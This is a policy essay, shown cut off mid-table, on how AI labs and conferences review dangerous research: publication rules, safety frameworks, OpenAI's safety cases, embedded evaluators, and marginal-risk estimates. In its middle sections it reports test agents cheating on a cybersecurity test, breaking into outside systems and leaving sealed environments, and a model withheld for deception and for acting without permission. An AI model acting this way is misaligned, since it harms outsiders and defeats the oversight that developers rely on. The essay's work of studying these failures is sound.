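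These records exist partly because institutions have to report accidents. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, they must report significant accidents in research with artificially combined or synthetic genetic material within 30 days, and even potential exposures in high-containment laboratories immediately. A policy that was still a draft in mid-November 2026 would extend reporting to natural pathogens that cause disease in people and to any incident at the two highest containment levels (NIH, 2026).

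A similar rule for AI could require researchers to report every time an agent reaches a computer outside its test environment, even if it does no harm. Someone would also have to count all the tests, because ten escapes in 100 tests would be alarming, while ten in 10 million might be tolerable.

But an AI accident rate would go out of date quickly. The ways people catch influenza change slowly, so an infection from 2005 is still informative. An AI agent that fails to escape this year may succeed next year if its developers connect it to a better language model. Lipsitch and Inglesby could also use what is known about how influenza spreads to estimate whether one infection would become a pandemic. Nobody has seen an escaped AI system cause a catastrophe, so the second number in the formula, the chance that an escape leads to one, would be little more than a guess.

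The US also enforces its system mostly through federal grants. An institution that takes federal life-science money must report potentially dangerous projects to its main funding agency, including those someone else pays for. An institution without federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) found no international rules for deciding whether such a project should go ahead. These gaps are large even in virology, and they would be larger in AI, where companies pay for the most powerful models themselves.

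## How AI companies review their own research

A company that funds its own AI research is often the only reviewer of that work, unless its researchers submit a paper to a conference. It has to decide whether its experiments are safe to run and whether to publish what it learns.

### Deciding what to publish

Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in what AI systems can do. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks of any sort, and includes work that makes language models more efficient. It was one of three areas into which Anthropic divided its work. The second, "alignment capabilities", develops ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and the third, "alignment science", tests how well those methods work.

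Under that rule, Anthropic would probably have kept the hypothetical training paper internal, although NeurIPS would let the authors publish it without mentioning misuse.

The rule depends on putting each project in the right area. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it. This made chatbots easier to control, but also more useful and so easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledged a debate about whether this was "really" safety research and said that it was. A company that classes such a method as alignment work can publish it under the rule, even if it advances capabilities more than a modest gain in efficiency would.

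Anthropic was also cautious about showing what its models could do. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, initially used it for safety research, and began to release it once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI had taken a related approach in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages.

Outsiders know about Google DeepMind's rules for papers largely from a Financial Times report of April 2025. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to TNW's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative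 AI, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher at the lab could not imagine it releasing its papers on the transformer now.

Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes an "end-to-end process" for identifying and managing risks in all of the company's AI development. This description is too general for an outsider to know what would happen to a dangerous paper.

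### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

A six-month embargo on a dangerous method could give other people time to prepare a defence. It also gives the company six months to build a product before rivals can copy the idea. A company could withhold a finding like the one in the training paper for either reason, so an outsider who learns only that it was withheld cannot tell which reason mattered.

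It is easier to tell whether a company withheld research for safety or commercial reasons when the two motives conflict. If a company finds a fault in its own model, people who rely on the model need to know, but the news could hurt sales. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. That looks more like a commercial decision than a safety one. DeepMind also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is harder to interpret, because a careful laboratory might delay such a paper until its rival had fixed the problem, since publishing at once could help attackers.

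Anthropic's policy fits its stated reason fairly well, because it singles out capabilities research rather than unfavorable results. But it also protects the company's methods from competitors. To judge any of these companies properly, an outsider would need to see the papers it withheld and the reasons it recorded at the time.

### Why model tests miss dangerous papers

A frontier safety framework is a company's set of rules for testing its most capable models and for responding if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. For example, a company might promise stronger security once a model can give real help with a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared three such policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that companies typically planned evaluations during training and both before and after deployment, and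 set conditions for halting development. Microsoft and Meta published such frameworks in early 2025.

The people who decide mostly work for the company or sit on its board. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) sets out the arrangements at three companies that year:

- At Anthropic, high-risk cases could go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.
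- At Google DeepMind, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold.
- At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

These arrangements change often. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risk. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

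Frameworks of this kind are poorly suited to reviewing a paper, because a paper on a method may have no model to test. Suppose models become dangerous when they are trained with 100 units of computing power, and a company discovers a method that doubles what each unit achieves. The company uses the method to train a model with 40 units, equivalent to 80 without it, and its tests find nothing alarming. It then publishes the method, still in compliance with its framework, and a rival with 60 units uses it to build a model equivalent to 120, which is past the danger threshold.

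The agent paper has a similar problem. Testers usually try to draw out everything a model can do, for example by giving it the best tools they have. But a later paper may describe better tools, so a model that was below a threshold in March could be above it in June without further training.

The protein paper does include a model, but a framework written for a company's most capable general models may not cover a specialised one. Even when there is a model to test, the results may not hold outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from these tests about how a model behaves elsewhere.

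OpenAI has proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, OpenAI's leaders want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a threshold. They suggest starting with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity cannot capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A paper on a better reasoning technique could therefore make models much more capable without moving them closer to a threshold based on perplexity. The proposal also did not specify who would enforce the limits.

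### What the law covers

The main legal duties apply to models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that count as frontier models under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or as general-purpose models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act. OpenAI carries out the framework's risk assessments on models it has released and, in some cases, on models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework also includes practices the law does not require.

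The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Testing in real-world conditions does not qualify for the second exemption, and other EU law still applies.

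A university that builds a model only to study it can therefore stay outside the Act. A company that builds one to sell comes under the Act when it puts the model on the market, but in practice it may have to start assessing the risks earlier to be ready. Publishing a paper does not by itself trigger the Act's duties for models, so the training paper would create none. If the protein team released its model as well as its paper, it would have to check whether the research exemption still covered the model.

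These exemptions spare scientists from clearing every experiment with a regulator. Their weakness is the assumption that a model does little harm before release.

### Tests that reached outside systems

In 2026, AI agents that companies were still testing harmed outsiders. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had left test environments it had meant to seal off and entered the systems of outside organisations. In September, another OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot during training.

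There may have been many more such cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". That is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the number of incidents gives little indication of how serious each one was.

The incidents exposed a difficulty with testing for dangerous capabilities. To find out whether its strongest model can break into computers, a company has to let that model try. Anthropic had anticipated part of this problem in *Core Views*. For research that deliberately trains traits such as deception into a model, it planned to use only models too weak to do serious harm. This rule makes sense for studying how a trait develops, but researchers can't learn how well the strongest model hacks by testing a weak one.

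Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale.

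OpenAI set its strictest requirements for work on hacking or on its Astra models. Much of the Astra work stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to a more secure environment, and the company prioritized moving safety and alignment research. Virologists similarly use stricter containment for more dangerous pathogens.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

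These measures were evidently not enough, since the September incident happened after OpenAI announced them. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. By November, the company said it could halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order.

### OpenAI's safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. For instance, the operator of a nuclear plant might have to explain why the reactor would stay safe if a pump failed.

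On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea to training. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The fullest account of the procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site:

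1. The training team explains how it will teach the model to behave, contain it and monitor it.
2. Someone else writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any of them can veto the run.
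4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, the company pauses every affected run.

If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, the run also stops automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the cause, publish its conclusions and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. The leaders in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews.

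This review is much closer to the life-science system than to a conference form, because it comes before the experiment and can stop it. The dissent also addresses a weakness of impact statements, whose authors often name a risk and then explain it away.

The vetoes are harder to assess because their value depends on how independently the three leaders judge. If each has an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5%. But they work for the same company, read the same document and want the same model to succeed, so they may miss the same flaws. If they always did, the chance would be 50%, the same as with one veto.

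In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well. He also argued that attempted misbehaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. US biosafety rules already treat potential exposures in a similar way.

The guidelines are also narrow. They cover only reinforcement learning and not the use or release of a model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A team that invented a cheaper training method could therefore follow the guidelines in every experiment and then publish the method.

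In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had put part of this into practice by introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It trained its frontier models without live internet access. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its review appears to be optional.

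OpenAI had also cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. This shows that the company will give up a product over bad test results, but OpenAI had already trained the model, so it is not evidence that a safety case would stop a dangerous experiment. The hold on its largest run in August is better evidence that OpenAI will delay research in advance, but that was before it proposed the guidelines.

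Delays put a company at a competitive disadvantage, which is one reason OpenAI wants common standards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complained it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories were taking comparable precautions. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

### Outside evaluators

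Companies also promised to let outsiders observe this work. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting independent evaluators in AI laboratories, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to give such evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, leaders of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR reports that the accord included a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

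The companies and evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. But an evaluator may need a trade secret to explain a risk, so safety was again hard to separate from commerce.

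By December, both companies had signed up evaluators, on quite different terms.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Important condition |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic cannot block publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest run of reinforcement learning | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
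| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the tests for alignment after training | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the broadest of these arrangements. Anthropic gave the researchers company laptops, office space and tools much like those its own risk assessors use. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need its permission to publish.

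Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, which makes Faculty less independent than a group of evaluators recommended. In an open letter, they argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November fell short of Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that the agreements are short pilots, six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo, and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved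 contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce will at least see documents from OpenAI's safety cases, so someone outside the company can check whether they contain real arguments. METR has broader access at Anthropic, so it might also be able to ask why the company withheld a paper and whether anyone had assessed the danger. But Anthropic can ask METR to remove details of model architecture from its reports, and a withheld capabilities paper might consist largely of such details. METR could then tell the public only that it had left something out and whether it thought the request was justified.

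## Estimating how much risk one paper adds

Anyone who assesses a dangerous paper, whether an evaluator inside a company or a reviewer for a conference, has to compare two futures. The paper's marginal risk is the difference between them:

marginal risk = P(catastrophe if published) − P(catastrophe if withheld)

P stands for probability, and both probabilities must cover the same period, such as the next ten years. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic in that period is 1.01% if the authors publish a method and 1% if they withhold it. The marginal risk is then 0.01%, or one chance in 10,000. It can be negative if the paper helps people protect themselves more than it helps attackers.

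Nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe with the paper or without it. The authors either publish or don't, so only one of the two futures happens, and people then see only whether a catastrophe took place, not how likely it was. To have a good chance of telling a 1% risk from a 1.01% risk with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need about 16 million copies of the world with the paper and as many without it.

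A reviewer therefore has to rely on factors that are easier to judge, such as whether others would soon find the same result, how much skill and equipment people would need to use it, whether it helps defenders, and whether it draws attention to a danger.

### Whether someone else would find it anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a framework in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* for judging whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote it for deliberate misuse, though they suggest in an appendix that it could also cover careless users. One of their main questions is whether attackers would get the knowledge without the paper, by discovering it themselves, learning it from each other, or reading it in someone else's paper.

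Researchers often defend publishing by arguing that someone else would soon have made the same discovery. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding it was futile. But the students started from OpenAI's published description. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, many people can rebuild a model from a paper, but very few could have had the original idea. A quick copy is therefore poor evidence that someone else was about to make the discovery.

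They also argue that researchers should ignore this excuse and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. Suppose five laboratories have found the same dangerous method, and each has a 50% chance of publishing it within a year. Each can calculate a 94% chance that at least one of the other four will publish, so its own silence would achieve little. All five will publish if they reason this way, but the method would stay private if they all followed a rule against publishing.

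This is a good argument about rules but a poor way to forecast the effect of a single paper. An author whose rival will publish the same result next week adds little risk by publishing today. The field-wide question makes more sense for a conference, which can apply one rule to thousands of papers.

A paper can also add risk when its result is already public. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists conditions under which a dangerous AI model would add nothing to the misuse risk from a rival's equally capable one. Malicious users must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The same conditions apply to papers. If a method has appeared only in an obscure thesis with code that no longer runs, a clear account of it at NeurIPS could still help an attacker a lot.

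### Who can use it

A result adds little risk if the people who want to misuse it cannot understand it or lack the equipment, or if they are so capable that they already have it. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone" between these extremes, where they can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. For example, a government weapons programme may not need a paper on toxin design, and a teenager with no laboratory cannot use it, but a small group with one trained biologist might be able to use it.

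Different parts of a release help different people:

| What the authors release | Who gains most |
|---|---|
| The scientific idea | Strong teams that had almost reached it themselves |
| Code | Less skilled people who could not write it from the paper |
| A trained model | People who cannot afford to train one |

A reviewer who judges a method only by how usable it is today may underestimate the danger. One objection to holding back GPT-2 was that users could not easily steer its text, so it would not be useful for propaganda. Other researchers had begun to solve that problem within the year. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a paper by the family of methods likely to follow from it. That is more realistic, but the reviewer then has to predict other people's research as well as assess the paper, and decide how much of the resulting risk to attribute to that one paper.

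### Defenders and attention

A paper can help defenders by giving them a solution or by warning them of a problem. Whether this does much good depends on whether they already knew, whether a solution exists, and how easily it spreads. Shevlane and Dafoe compare several fields:

- **Software flaws.** Programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet, so disclosure usually favours defenders.
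- **Door locks.** In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock systems, one building at a time.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs, but a centrifuge design is no help to someone building a shelter.

They think much AI misuse is closer to the locks, because AI can imitate people and so exploits habits that society depends on. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detection is only a partial solution. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that the articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards.

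"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) tentatively concludes that publication makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This conclusion rests on theory and examples, not measurement, and most of the examples involve deceiving people. An AI agent that finds flaws in software is closer to the computer security case, because the defence is again to fix the software. The conclusion also leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

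Authors can't easily tell whether drawing attention to a danger adds or reduces risk, because a warning reaches both attackers and defenders. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders already know about it and the warning adds little. A warning is most valuable when the danger is hard to spot, but that is also when it is most likely to give an attacker a new idea. An author has to guess which side will read the paper sooner and act on it faster.

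### Turning time into risk

A simple model of how a paper changes the timing of events can combine some of these considerations into a number. Suppose a danger will arrive in 2030 and a defence against it in 2035, and the probability of catastrophe is *r* in each of the five years between. The total risk is then about 5*r*.

Now suppose a paper makes the danger arrive *t* years sooner. The undefended period becomes *t* years longer. If the paper also makes the defence arrive *s* years sooner, the period becomes *s* years shorter. The change in total risk is therefore:

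added risk ≈ *r*(*t* − *s*)

The table uses an invented value of 0.2% a year for *r*, which is roughly one chance in 50 per decade. The last column is based on an assumed death toll of 1 million people per catastrophe.

| Danger arrives sooner by | Defence arrives sooner by | Added risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0.0005% | 5 |
| 1 month | 0 | 0.017% | 170 |
| 1 year | 0 | 0.2% | 2,000 |
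| 1 month | 1 month | 0 | 0 |
| 1 month | 2 months | −0.017% | 170 fewer |

An ethics reviewer would probably treat the paper in the top row very differently from the one that brings the danger forward by a year, but may not be able to tell from the manuscripts which is which. Suppose a conference decided to restrict any paper that added more than 0.01%. For a paper that did nothing for defenders, the cutoff would be bringing the danger forward by 18 days, so the reviewer would have to distinguish a paper that saves attackers two weeks from one that saves them three. Nobody records when a result would have appeared if its authors had not published it, and the authors themselves may not know who else is working on the problem.

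A paper can also help defenders, which makes its effect on risk even less certain. A paper that brings the danger forward by 30 days adds risk if it brings the defence forward by 29 days, but reduces risk if it brings the defence forward by 31. *r* is no better known. If *r* could be anywhere from 0.02% to 2% and *t* anywhere from a day to a year, the highest estimate is 36,500 times the lowest.

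The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- The danger and the defence would both arrive without the paper. If nobody else would ever have found the method, the paper creates the whole undefended period. With no defence for 50 years, the added risk would be about 10%.
- The danger arrives before the defence in either case. If a vaccine will be ready five years before anyone can make the virus, making the virus possible a month sooner adds nothing.
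- The paper changes the dates but not *r*. A paper that makes an attack easier could raise *r* from 0.2% to 0.3%. Over five undefended years that would add 0.5%, or 30 times as much as a one-month acceleration.
- The yearly risk is constant, and it drops to zero as soon as the defence arrives. Real defences are incomplete and spread slowly.
- The total risk is small. Adding up the years overstates it when it is large.

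For some papers, past trends can put an upper limit on *t*. The invented training paper halves the cost of training a neural network. If other improvements would normally halve the cost every year, the paper puts the field at most about a year ahead, which adds no more than 0.2% in the model. If another team would have found an equally good method within a month, the gain shrinks to a month. But a trend gives no lower limit, and it can't be used to estimate *s*. Cheaper training also makes safety experiments cheaper, so *s* could be nearly as large as *t*. It could also be close to zero if the main obstacle to safety is something that cheaper training doesn't speed up, such as passing a law.

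Researchers who quantify the risk from AI models face similar problems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, covers scenarios such as cyberattacks. It first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies and expert judgement, and then estimates how much risk the models add.

 

That order of work does not apply to loss of control, because there is no earlier level of risk to start from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) translates companies' thresholds for hacking ability into added expected harm per year, but every value in the calculation is an illustrative guess. It does not model the harm from AI systems that automate AI research, and instead proposes measuring the pace of AI progress, establishing a trend, and checking whether a new model departs from it. A single paper would rarely have a noticeable effect on such a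 trend.

### Comparing a release with what already exists

An assessor can make some progress without a probability by comparing a new release with the tools people already have. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework of this kind for open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. An assessor works through six steps:

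1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, though that does not make them wrong. For instance, researchers might show that a language model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus but not check whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

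They then worked through two cases, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because someone with no skill at editing photographs could use a model adapted to one victim, and many such models run on an ordinary laptop.

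The conclusion about security flaws dates from early 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Since then, AI agents have broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Those agents did not run on open models, but the break-ins are a good reason to repeat the assessment.

Under the six steps, authors who write that they have made only a small improvement would have to say what it improves on and what currently stops attackers. The protein team in the invented example could run its model and older design tools on the same harmless targets and report how much better the new model is. The team could also ask whether a company that makes DNA to order would notice a request for a toxin. These checks would show whether the model makes an attack easier, though not how probable an attack is.

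Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative, so the framework is of little use for assessing the agent paper's gravest risk.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by comparison with existing alternatives. Almost two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) said that most evaluations still did not make this comparison systematically.

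### A trial with 153 novices

The closest experimental evidence on marginal risk comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

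The participants attempted tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure of success was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four people in the group with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the group without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

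The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that models made no difference.

Other results pointed towards a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiply success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

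Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

Above all, the trial measured the effect of access to a model, not the effect of a paper. Both groups could read published research online. To measure what a paper adds, researchers would have to give it to one group and keep it from the other. If the paper raised the success rate from 6.6% to 7.6%, they would need about 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the paper were dangerous, the trial itself would add risk by teaching the paper's method to about 10,000 people.

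Even a perfect trial of that kind would measure only one part of the marginal risk, which is how many novices can use a result. It would not measure how many people want to kill with it or whether another team would have published it a month later. The trial is still relevant to papers, because if language models do help novices follow laboratory methods, a paper that was too difficult for most attackers when it came out could become more dangerous years later.

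### The rising baseline

Critics of using marginal risk object that each release raises the baseline risk against which the next one is judged. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with today's tools, and each of 20 papers raises that chance by a tenth of its current value. Each author can truthfully say that the new paper adds only a little to what attackers can already do, but after all 20 papers the chance is 6.7%.

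*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two standards that developers tend to mix up. It uses "pre-AI" for a comparison with, say, the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" for a comparison with the most dangerous models already available. In the example, the last paper looks harmless by the post-AI standard but part of a nearly sevenfold increase by the pre-AI standard.

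OpenAI's release of the open model gpt-oss-120b shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology before releasing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The release therefore added little risk compared with those open models, though it was one of several releases that together added much more compared with a world that had no open models of that quality.

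Williams and colleagues found comparisons with rivals in at least six of the 13 safety frameworks that companies and laboratories had published by October 2025. OpenAI's framework let it reduce safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that the reduction did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival. Under Meta's framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this means that two equally dangerous models could both stay below the threshold, because the catastrophe could happen with either one.

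Williams and colleagues warn that the least careful company could set the standard for everyone, or that risk could build up through steps too small to notice. They add that a company usually cannot tell how good a rival's safeguards are. An author who claims that a dangerous method is "already available" may likewise not know whether attackers can use the older version.

The main reply is that marginal risk is still the right measure of what one decision changes, because withholding a recipe that everyone has makes nobody safer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defends the measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Absolute terms also help with the 20 papers. The first and last both increase the risk by 10%, but the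 first adds only 0.1 percentage points and the last adds about 0.6.

Another reply is to fix the baseline at a past date, which would stop the standard from slipping. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body, points out that this could hold back careful developers while others carry on with weaker safeguards, but leaves open whether to fix the baseline. A fixed baseline would also be a problem for papers, because as tools improve, more and more ordinary papers would exceed the 2023 standard, and a conference could end up flagging most of its submissions.

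Assessors could also report both comparisons. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but says this should not be the only comparison. A reviewer could then use the recent baseline to decide about one paper while someone else tracked the total risk, a job that nobody at conferences currently has.

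A limit on how fast total risk increases would address the objection more directly. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can make each step look acceptable by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. A limit on how much risk a developer may add per year would prevent this, though the post's author had not seen anyone propose one. The limit would also have to apply to all developers combined, since ten companies that each add 1% a month together add about 10% a month.

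A commenter on the post gave an example in which marginal risk fails as a measure even though every number is known. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The total risk is about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so each developer adds less than 3 percentage points. These three marginal risks add up to less than 9 points, leaving about 80 points unaccounted for.

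## Dividing responsibility when many papers add to one risk

The three developers' marginal risks added up to far less than the total risk. The marginal risks of papers can also add up to far less than the total, or to far more.

Suppose ten papers together create a 1% risk of catastrophe. Each describes one step in making a pathogen more dangerous, and an attacker needs all ten steps. If any one paper had stayed private, there would be no risk. Each paper's marginal risk is therefore 1%, and the ten marginal risks add up to 10%.

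Now suppose the papers describe ten different ways to do the same thing, and an attacker needs only one. Withholding a single paper doesn't reduce the risk, because attackers can use the other nine. Each paper's marginal risk is therefore zero, and the ten marginal risks add up to zero.

| | Attacker needs all ten | Attacker needs any one |
|---|---|---|
| Actual total risk | 1% | 1% |
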